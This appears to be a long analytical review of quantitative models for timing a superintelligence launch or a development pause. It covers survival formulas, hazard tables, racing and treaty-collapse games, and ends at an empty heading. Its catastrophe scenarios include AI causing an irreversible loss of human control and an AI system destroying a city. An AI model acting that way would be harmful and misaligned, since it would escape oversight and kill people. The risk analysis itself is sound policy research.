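The model assumes that humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good. If it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard of d a year. Because no danger remains after a successful launch, the survival formula needs only two factors, for lasting until time T and for coming through a launch of risk q:

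S = e^(−dT) × (1 − q)

Suppose that safety work lowers the launch risk in proportion to its current size, at a rate g, so that q = q₀e^(−gT), where q₀ is the risk of launching today. Differentiating S shows how survival changes as the launch moves later:

S′ = e^(−dT) × [gq − d(1 − q)]

The term gq is what another year of safety work gains. The term d(1 − q) is what another year of background danger costs, and it includes the factor 1 − q because a background catastrophe makes no difference if the launch would have killed everyone anyway. Delay pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal, and the moment for launching is best, when

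q = d / (g + d)

Binder tried a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. It is then best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. If a launch today carries a 50% risk, another year of work cuts that risk by about 5 percentage points, while the background hazard lowers the chance of survival by only 0.05 points, so waiting is clearly right. At a launch risk of 1%, the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 0.1 points. The launch risk takes 39 years to fall from 50% to 1%, and the overall chance of survival is e^(−0.039) × 0.99, or 95%.

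Other values give very different waits, again starting from a 50% risk:

| Background hazard a year (d) | Rate of safety progress a year (g) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 11 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 118 years | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 17% | 220 years | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | None | 50% |
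| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |

A higher background hazard justifies launching sooner and accepting more risk, which is one reason a government that fears for its own survival may gamble more than humanity should. The optimal wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress finishes the work soon and very slow progress makes waiting almost useless. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model of the interests of people now alive.

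The formula for the best moment to launch does not include today's launch risk, which affects only how long humanity has to wait for that moment. The effect is modest in Binder's example, where someone who puts today's risk at 90% should wait 45 years and someone who puts it at 50% should wait 39. Two people who disagree sharply about p(doom) could therefore support nearly the same launch date if they agree about g and d.

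Launching too early is a worse mistake than launching too late. In the same example, launching twenty years before the best moment lowers the chance of survival by 4.3 percentage points, while launching twenty years after it lowers the chance by only 1.1 points. This is because the launch risk rises steeply the earlier the launch, while the background hazard adds up slowly.

The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero. Under such a hazard, humanity's chance of surviving without a launch falls towards zero over time, so any launch with some chance of success is better than waiting forever. There is also a limit to how long waiting can be worthwhile. If a launch today has a 50% chance of success and the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting more than 693 years must be worse than launching today, because humanity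 would have less than a 50% chance of surviving that long. Anyone who defends a permanent ban has to reject the premise that the hazard will persist.

### McAleese's straight line

McAleese also starts from a 50% launch risk, but assumes it falls by about one percentage point a year, so that alignment takes about 50 years to solve. McAleese compares this yearly reduction with Ord's estimates of other dangers. Natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together pose a risk of about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year of alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years with little added risk.

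New technologies are a larger threat. Besides engineered pandemics, Ord lists two other groups of human-made risks, at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. If all three are independent, their combined risk is about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI, or becoming so, developing AI sooner might reduce the total risk.

That conclusion compares the wrong quantities, because timing depends on how much each risk changes with another year of delay. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.09% a year, so a one-point reduction in AI risk is eleven times as large. Even if the other technologies carried a 20% risk this century, twice Ord's figure for AI, a year's delay would add about 0.2 points of risk from them while reducing AI risk by one point.

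But the risk from a new technology may come all at once when the technology arrives, in which case the order of arrival matters. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity handle the other technologies safely, but only those that arrive after it. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 5% risk, and that next year a new biotechnology will bring an 8% risk that only a superintelligence could prevent. Launching today gives a 95% chance of survival. Facing the biotechnology first, and launching later at a 1% risk, gives 0.92 × 0.99, or 91%. But if launching today carries a 30% risk, it gives only a 70% chance. McAleese accepts that hurrying to build superintelligence could cancel the benefits of having it first by leaving less time for alignment, and prefers to change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

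The straight line is the weakest part of the model. It implies that going from 2% to 1% is as easy as going from 50% to 49%, although the last problems are often the hardest. McAleese recognises that returns may diminish, but guesses that this is offset because more people are entering the field and their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the first superintelligence. McAleese adds that even if progress is uneven, its average rate is still linear. This is true of any process between two dates, and it doesn't help in choosing when to build, because that choice depends on the rate at the time.

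The best time to launch depends heavily on how launch risk falls over time. If other technologies pose a risk of 0.09% a year and launch risk falls in a straight line, it is best to wait the full 50 years until launch risk reaches zero, which gives a 96% chance of survival. If launch risk instead falls each year by 2% of whatever remains, it also drops by one percentage point in the first year, but it is still 18% after 50 years. The best wait is then about 124 years, and the chance of survival is 86%. An observer could not tell the two curves apart from the first few years of progress.

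Both models also assume that an aligned superintelligence ends all other dangers. It could plausibly reduce them a lot, but being aligned and intelligent doesn't guarantee that it would eliminate them. Governments might even go to war over a system that threatened their interests. If a launch removed only half the background hazard, only that half would be a reason to launch sooner. In Binder's example, it would then be best to wait 46 years, until the launch risk had fallen to 0.5%.

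### When the systems under construction are already dangerous

Binder and McAleese both treat the danger from AI as coming from a single launch. In practice, companies build a series of increasingly capable systems, and each may be dangerous while the company works on the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the last stretch of this process, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In this model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control.

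The monthly hazard at any point is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−K)

where F is the capability of the best current model and speed is how fast F is rising. The *state hazard*, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for a month. The *step hazard*, k, is the danger of each gain in capability, since nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. K is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against both. Each addition of 0.69 to K halves the hazard.

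State hazard in this model comes from AI itself, whereas Binder's background hazard comes from everything else. Slower development therefore adds state hazard even in a world with no other dangers, because the company spends longer at each level of capability. The total step hazard stays the same, because the company still passes through the same levels. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Slowing down or pausing can still be worthwhile if safety researchers use the extra months to build up knowledge.

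In Gan's main example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start cuts this to 40%. The calculation uses cumulative hazards:

1. A 75% chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, since e^(−1.386) is 25%.
2. A month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 to K, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months remove 64%, leaving 0.493.
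3. The existing model stays in use during the pause. It is still fairly weak, so a year of it adds only 0.018.
4. The new total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

The 40% is an assumption about pauses, not a finding. Both percentages come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which gives them "for the sake of example". Gan acknowledges choosing the figure of 0.086 so that the model would reproduce them.

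The original 40% was the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's danger every month and the government caps it, not the risk under a pause. Such a cap would also push companies to withdraw models that misbehave, monitor the others closely and use safer but more expensive designs. In converting the figure, Gan attributes all of these benefits to twelve extra months of research, so 0.086 probably overstates what time alone would achieve.

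### Why the date of a pause matters

The value of pausing for a month, measured as the cumulative hazard it removes, is roughly

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model running for the month. New knowledge is worth more when there is more danger left for it to reduce. At the start of the 18 months, a month is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Later on A shrinks and w grows, and in month 16 the value turns negative.

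The change is sudden because capability grows slowly for a year and then shoots up. Three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. Applying Gan's formulas to the same 12-month pause at different dates gives:

| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Monthly hazard of the current model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 40% |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 52% |
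| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 90% |
| No pause | | | 75% |

A year's pause at month 17 makes catastrophe more likely than no pause at all, because people would live for that year with a system that is already very dangerous. A government that waits for an alarming model before ordering a pause might make this mistake. This result assumes the dangerous model stays in use. If the company could switch it off or lock it away, w would be much smaller and a late pause could still reduce the risk.

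The effect of a pause also depends on how the company uses its computing power in the meantime. If it moves the computing power it was using to improve its models into safety research, and keeps the rest of the schedule the same, a pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 15%. If it instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed, and a pause stops being worthwhile before month 15.

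The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late than early. It argues that going too fast is riskiest near the end, and that by then AI systems are smart enough to make each month of alignment and governance work more productive. Bostrom similarly favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Gan tests how strong these effects would have to be. If only the productivity of safety research changes, tripling over the 18 months, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the start. If instead half of what researchers learn from early models fails to apply to later ones, the best date moves to month 2, but the gain is negligible. When both hold, the best date is month 9, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. Later research is more useful in that case, but the company also has to get through the earlier months with less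 protection.

The same disagreement affects the choice between policies. One proposal from the AI Futures Project sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, which leaves less for improving models and slows development mostly in its early stages. Another caps the monthly risk, which slows development mostly at the end. Gan adjusts both rules so that each delays development by at most a year, and finds these chances of catastrophe:

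| Productivity of safety research | Minimum shares | Cap on monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main example | 16% | 64% |
| Triples during the 18 months | 12% | 10% |
| Half as high throughout | 40% | 96% |

The cap is slightly better if safety research becomes much more productive, and far worse otherwise. In the last row it raises the risk above 75%, because the company spends many extra months with dangerous models and learns little. Part of the gap between the columns is unrelated to timing, because the minimum shares also guarantee safety research a quarter of all computing power from the start. Still, the AI Futures Project's preference for the cap depends on an untested claim about research productivity.

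If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a company that resumes can also move faster through the later, more dangerous stages. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would spend less time with dangerous models afterwards. This assumes that moving through the stages twice as fast makes each step no more dangerous. If haste does make each step riskier, the computing power that built up during the pause could make resuming more dangerous. McAleese adds that abundant cheap hardware would let more groups build a superintelligence, including some that could not afford a safety team.

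The AI Futures Project's team agree that it would be good for companies to slow down sharply before this final stretch, once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expected at various dates from 2027 to 2030. In August they disagreed about slowing down immediately, which some thought clearly worthwhile and others thought neutral or slightly good. Slowing down early sets a precedent and gives regulators practice, but may leave less time to spare in the dangerous stage.

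### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed some ceiling and that its companies will never fall far enough behind schedule for a rival to overtake them. Gan spends most of the paper examining when it can keep both promises. The main example allows a delay of 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

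Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it would need at full speed and the 12 extra months the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the main example, even 30 months are not enough, and no policy can keep both promises.

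Gan then looks for a policy that does keep them. In the most cautious version, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the schedule takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main example. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Between 57% and 69%, nobody has shown whether any policy would work.

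Much of the loss falls on customers, who receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as in the main example, the company could resume serving customers after only 7.5 months, using almost 39% of its computing power. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

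A ceiling on the monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The chance under the policy with the ceiling is only 8% because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would address the danger more directly.

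These results assume that companies obey, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that a fixed deadline adequately represents a rival. The starting value of 75% is also much higher than most estimates. When Gan starts from 25%, 10% or 5% instead and lowers the ceiling to match, the 57% and 69% thresholds stay the same. In those cases, what a government can promise depends mainly on how well safety research works.

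### What anyone knows about the rate of safety progress

According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The available figures are guesses, or follow from other guesses:

| Source | Reduction in AI risk from the first year of work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2% (from 50% to 49%) | Personal estimate |
| Binder | 10% | Assumption for illustration |
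| Greenblatt's Plans A and E | 26% | Estimated risks of 7% and 75%, about ten years apart |
| Gan | 64% | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's example |

The last two lines give reductions in cumulative hazard, which are close to the reductions in risk when the risk is small. The Greenblatt figure comes from assuming the hazard falls by the same proportion every year, and it too probably overstates what time alone would achieve.

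The figures differ partly because they describe different periods. McAleese was considering human researchers in 2022, and Gan a time when AI systems can do much of the work. But risk cannot keep falling by 64% a year for long if Greenblatt is roughly right. Ten years at that rate would reduce a 75% risk to less than 0.01%, whereas he expects a risk of 7%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, uses the same monthly figure of 0.086, fitted to a judgment about risk in the same way. Finding the figure in both papers therefore gives a reader no more evidence for it than finding it in one.

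The range is so wide that the value of waiting even one year is very uncertain. In Binder's model, a year's delay lowers a 50% launch risk to 45% if g is 10%, and to about 18% at Gan's rate. For a country that can wait only a year before a rival catches up, the delay would help modestly at the first rate, but at Gan's it would be one of the most valuable things a government could do.

The people closest to the work also disagree about how much an extra year or two would help. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow down so that efforts to prevent risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he bases his hopes for an extra year or two on how much insight current models offer into what goes wrong. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to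 align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Suppose that safety work cuts the launch risk from 50% to 10% within two years, and that afterwards the risk falls by only 5% a year. The first two years would then greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei hopes, but Lifland would not call a 10% risk very small. With a background hazard of 0.1%, humanity would wait another 33 years under Binder's rule, until the risk reached 2%. The right time to launch depends on how fast the risk is falling near the end, and fast progress at the beginning is weak evidence of that later rate.

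In the meantime, researchers could look for evidence on how much a given amount of safety work reduces dangerous behaviour in today's models, and on whether methods developed on one model still work on a stronger one. The second question may matter as much as the first. If half of what researchers learn doesn't carry over to stronger models, the cautious policy in Gan's example needs safety research to be 107% as productive as in the main example, instead of 69%.

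## When rivals, governments and the public react

The risk under a strategy depends partly on how others respond to it. A sole decision-maker could wait until the launch risk had fallen far enough, but a company that waits may lose to a less careful rival, and a government that signs a treaty may see others break it.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and ranges from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success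 is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (en)

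or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
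|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of where the teams stand. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more cautious, but only up to the point of complete safety.

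But sharing information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and μ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if it also knows the other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5, e = 0.5 and private knowledge, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the model is better evidence about whether a change raises or lowers the risk than about how large the risk is.

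### Releasing too early

Rivals can also compete on when they release. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each start developing an AI system at the same time. Waiting makes a firm's system better and less harmful, with diminishing returns, but the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Economists call this a preemption game because each firm gains by moving just before the other.

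In Qi's example, quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), harm is the square of the gap between quality and 100%, and firms discount future profits by 10% per unit of time. A firm with no rival releases at time 2.40, when quality has reached 91%. A planner who also counts the harm waits until 2.64. With two firms, each prefers to lead rather than follow once taking 70% of the market with a poor system is worth as much as taking 30% later with a good one. That happens at 0.38, when quality is only 32% and the harm is about 90 times what it would be at the planner's release time.

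Nearly all of this gap comes from competition, since a lone firm that ignores harm waits almost as long as the planner. But this result depends on Qi's assumption that more capable systems are safer. If they are more dangerous, a lone firm could also release its system far too early.

Qi has both firms releasing at 0.38. This contradicts the paper's earlier proof that two firms can't release together so soon, because either would gain by releasing slightly before the other. In the usual solution to such games, one firm releases at 0.38, the other waits until 2.40, and they earn equal profits. Social welfare, by Qi's measure, is about 0.06 in that outcome, −0.59 if both release early, and 0.71 under the planner.

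Qi also finds that a minimum quality standard can achieve the planner's date, while a tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78 and binding promises can delay it to 2.40. The profits Qi assumes don't support the further claim that a compulsory waiting period between announcement and release backfires. Qi argues that firms would announce earlier to keep their place in the race, and regulators would then freeze a worse system for review. But the waiting period reduces the leader's and the follower's profits in the same proportion, so the announcement stays at 0.38 and the same system comes out later.

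### Whether rivals hold back too

In both of these models, each actor makes one choice and cannot punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, measured relative to a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the hazard is low, and hold back enough to avoid getting ahead of safety knowledge if it is high. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

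For a constant hazard, their formulas imply that pacing earns the pair more than racing only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g) times the yearly profit growth from racing. If racing raises profits by 10% a year and g is 0.6, the threshold is 4% a year. At 3% a year, both firms would prefer to race, although the chance of disaster within 30 years would be 59%. Because the firms care only about lost profits, they may take a risk that nobody else would accept.

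Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps in their model, although it does harm in the earlier one. Which result applies depends on whether rivals still have time to react to what they learn.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a 2026 experiment in which people's choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how company heads would act, but it suggests that estimates should allow for a developer taking more risks with safety when it falls behind.

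Governments face similar choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four situations for two rival states. Both may pause because they greatly fear catastrophe. Both may race towards probable ruin because each fears the other's victory more, especially when they are nearly level. A frontrunner may pause alone. Or each may want to pause only if the other does. In this last case, suppose a state rates its prospects at 80 if both pause, 70 if it races alone, 50 if both race and 20 if it pauses alone. It should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Inspections can persuade it to pause by raising that confidence, but if racing alone were worth 90, the state would race however likely it thought its rival was to pause.

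*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what one company can achieve alone. It extends the model of the last stretch before AI surpasses top experts by including three competing companies. When they race, the stretch again takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%, but this rule is close to a ban because it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for improving models. If the rule may delay development by at most a year, the risk is 47%.

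When one company adopts the slowest pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Qi reports. However, the size of the benefit depends on the assumed strength of competition, which Gan chose so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on better models.

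The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of AI development. In the same model, if the accord led every company to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall even though the companies would also race faster, but it would still be 54%.

### When better safety invites a riskier launch

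People who feel safer often take more risks, which is known as risk compensation. In Binder's example, where safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk falls to about 1%. A government that puts the danger to its own survival at 1% a year, ten times the background hazard to humanity, would launch at 9%. A safety technique that lowers the launch risk to between 1% and 9% could therefore trigger a launch that humanity should not want.

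Suppose a careful project could launch today at a 2% risk but is waiting until the risk falls to 1%, which will take seven years. A threatened government could launch today at a 20% risk and would need almost eight years to reduce that to a level it would accept. The careful project therefore launches first, and the total risk, including seven years of background danger, is 1.7%. Now suppose the project publishes a technique that cuts the government's launch risk to 8%. The government finds this acceptable and launches immediately, raising the total risk from 1.7% to 8%.

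This result holds only if the careful project exists. If the government were the only actor, it would eventually launch at a 9% risk anyway, so publishing the technique would reduce the risk. Sharing everything would also avoid most of the harm, since the government would then launch at a 2% risk. Partial help is dangerous when it goes to an impatient actor who would otherwise have lost to a more careful one.

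The three racing companies show a milder form of risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Gan finds that they would speed up, leaving the risk at 66%. This would undo about a quarter of the gain, but the research would still be worth doing.

### How a slowdown breaks down

An international slowdown has to survive political quarrels for as long as the plan requires. Astral Codex Ten points to the American and Russian arms treaties START and New START, which lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them. It also cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If one side leaves an AI treaty, the race may start again.

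An agreement can also fail because someone cheats. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing computing power, and that a secret project using it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better algorithms and chips would make such a project easier. Once someone can train a dangerous system on the computers of an ordinary university, inspectors can no longer rule out hidden projects by watching large data centres.

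Even chips that everyone knows about can weaken a deal. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country whose AI is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. But if computing power keeps doubling every six months, a follower that cheats two years into the pause needs less than six months. The leader then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. *AI 2040* proposes a five-year pause, but it would also put new chips under joint control, which could slow the growth in computing power that causes the problem.

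To include collapse in a survival estimate, an analyst can give it a hazard rate, c. A treaty then lasts T years with probability e^(−cT). If a planned launch at that point has a risk of q, and a collapse leads to a race with a risk of r, the total risk, leaving other dangers aside, is

e^(−cT) × q + (1 − e^(−cT)) × r

If g is the yearly rate of safety progress, another year of treaty is worthwhile as long as the safety gained, gq, exceeds the added danger from collapse, c(r − q). The best moment to launch is therefore when q = cr / (g + c). This is Binder's rule again, with collapse in place of extinction. Suppose the risk of a planned launch starts at 60% and falls by 10% a year, while a race always carries a 60% risk:

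| Yearly hazard of collapse | Launch when the risk reaches | Planned length of treaty | Chance that it lasts | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18 years | 70% | 25% |
| 5% | 20% | 11 years | 58% | 37% |
| 10% | 30% | 7 years | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 2 years | 40% | 56% |

The arms treaties suggest a hazard of about 3% a year, and the Iran deal about 50%. These agreements all ended, so they probably overstate how fragile treaties are in general. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is still in force.

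A build-up of hardware during the treaty could make the later race more dangerous. If r is 80% and c is 5%, the best treaty length falls from 11 years to 8, and the total risk rises from 37% to 44%. But safety research done under a treaty is still available after the treaty ends. If a rushed launch is always twice as dangerous as a planned one at the same date, extending the treaty is worthwhile whenever g is greater than c.

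The annual risk that a treaty collapses may also change over time. If it is 2% for ten years and then rises to 10% because hidden projects are maturing, the treaty has about a 50% chance of lasting fifteen years, compared with 74% if the risk stays at 2%.

### Harm from a badly made pause

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. A commenter on the paper called most of the list "strawmen" and answered it almost point by point:

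| Possible harm | Reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse to pause again when it matters | Perhaps true of a pause in 2023, but unlikely in 2026 |
| Bad rules create paperwork without safety; work moves underground, abroad or into the military; signatories cheat | These are failures to achieve a pause, and don't make racing any safer |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps forward when the pause ends | A successful pause would stop that progress too |
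| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and other dangers | More advanced AI may add more danger than it removes |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and politics more hostile | The economy prospered without such AI before |
| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian government | Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without this |
| AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside | This is happening anyway |
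| A temporary pause becomes permanent | A pause should end when the world agrees to end it, not on a fixed date |

Bostrom also worries that ignored warnings will discredit those who gave them, that talk of a pause will intensify competition between countries, and that some campaigners will turn violent.

A failed pause is not necessarily worse than a race, because work that moves abroad under a pause might have been just as dangerous at home. But a government can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so the estimate should count each harm only to the extent that attempting one makes it more likely or more severe.

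The harms also depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use up its own lead on safety, since this requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. However, current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strict international ban could limit military projects, but it is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because no country would continue the work. Leaders might also keep postponing a launch.

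### Accidents as warnings

Accidents could alarm the public enough to make a ban possible. Cappelen and colleagues argue that preventing small accidents may therefore have a hidden downside. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI. Ten years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned research on such systems in time.

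To have this effect, an accident must be large enough to frighten people, be clearly caused by AI, and have no easy fix. Larger accidents are less likely, though, and the largest would leave nobody to impose a ban. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the age of airships, and Three Mile Island, which injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States.

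They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using any accident that does occur to build support for a ban. For example, campaigners could hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad actors. This may also be a reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents over licensing systems before release, since licensing prevents more of the accidents that could build support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because it would do direct harm and might barely affect the chance of a ban.

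The paper's own counterexamples are a serious problem for its argument. Cars kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban. People tend to blame human error or a faulty part. None of the precedents has held back a technology for anything like the thousands of years discussed in the paper.

The Crucial Scenario also assumes that the safety technology is useless against the later system. Suppose that a lasting ban would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 10%, and that losing the city would raise the chance of such a ban from 5% to 15%. The overall risk is then 38.5% if the technology saves the city and 35.5% if it doesn't. But if the technology also lowers the later risk without a ban from 40% to 36%, saving the city brings the overall risk down to 34.7%, which is lower than if the city is lost. Saving the city gives the lower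 overall risk as long as the technology reduces the later risk without a ban by more than about 3 percentage points, or about 0.6 points if the accident would raise the chance of a ban by 2 points instead of 10.

A failed attack could also serve as a warning. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban, and an AI system trying and failing to destroy a city would be a spectacular one. Companies could install the safety technology and tell the public what it had stopped. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that campaigners might fake an accident, but if the fraud were exposed, people would be less likely to believe the next real warning.

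## Whether risk stays low enough after the transition

A ban has to last as long as the danger does, and the safety that follows a successful launch also has to last. Binder and McAleese assume that an aligned superintelligence ends all other dangers, so nothing after the launch affects their choice of strategy. If they are wrong, humanity could survive the transition and still die out a few centuries later.

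### The finite-hazard condition

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) express the chance of surviving forever as e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the whole future. This chance is above zero only if H is finite.

A constant hazard rate fails this test, however small. At 0.1% a year, H reaches 1 after 1,000 years, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. After 10,000 years, H is 10 and the chance is 0.005%. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, H never exceeds 0.1% × 100 / ln 2, or 0.144, so the chance of surviving forever is about 87%.

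A hazard that falls towards zero can still fall too slowly:

| Hazard rate after t years | Survival to 1,000 years | To 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1% / (1 + t/100) | 79% | 63% | 0% |
| 0.1% / (1 + t/100)² | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 87% | 87% | 87% |

With the slowly falling rate in the second line, H grows without limit, but so gradually that humanity still has a 40% chance of lasting a million years. An analyst looking only a few thousand years ahead therefore needs H to be small enough at the end of that period, even if it later grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural disasters out of their condition, since these would probably end humanity eventually. A natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year leaves a 99.7% chance of lasting 3,000 years, but only a 32% chance of lasting a million.

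Averaging the possible hazard rates before calculating survival can greatly understate humanity's long-run chances. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year, with a 20% chance that it halves every century and an 80% chance that it stays constant. Humanity then has a 17% chance of lasting 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the case in which the rate falls. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.03%.

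### The time of perils

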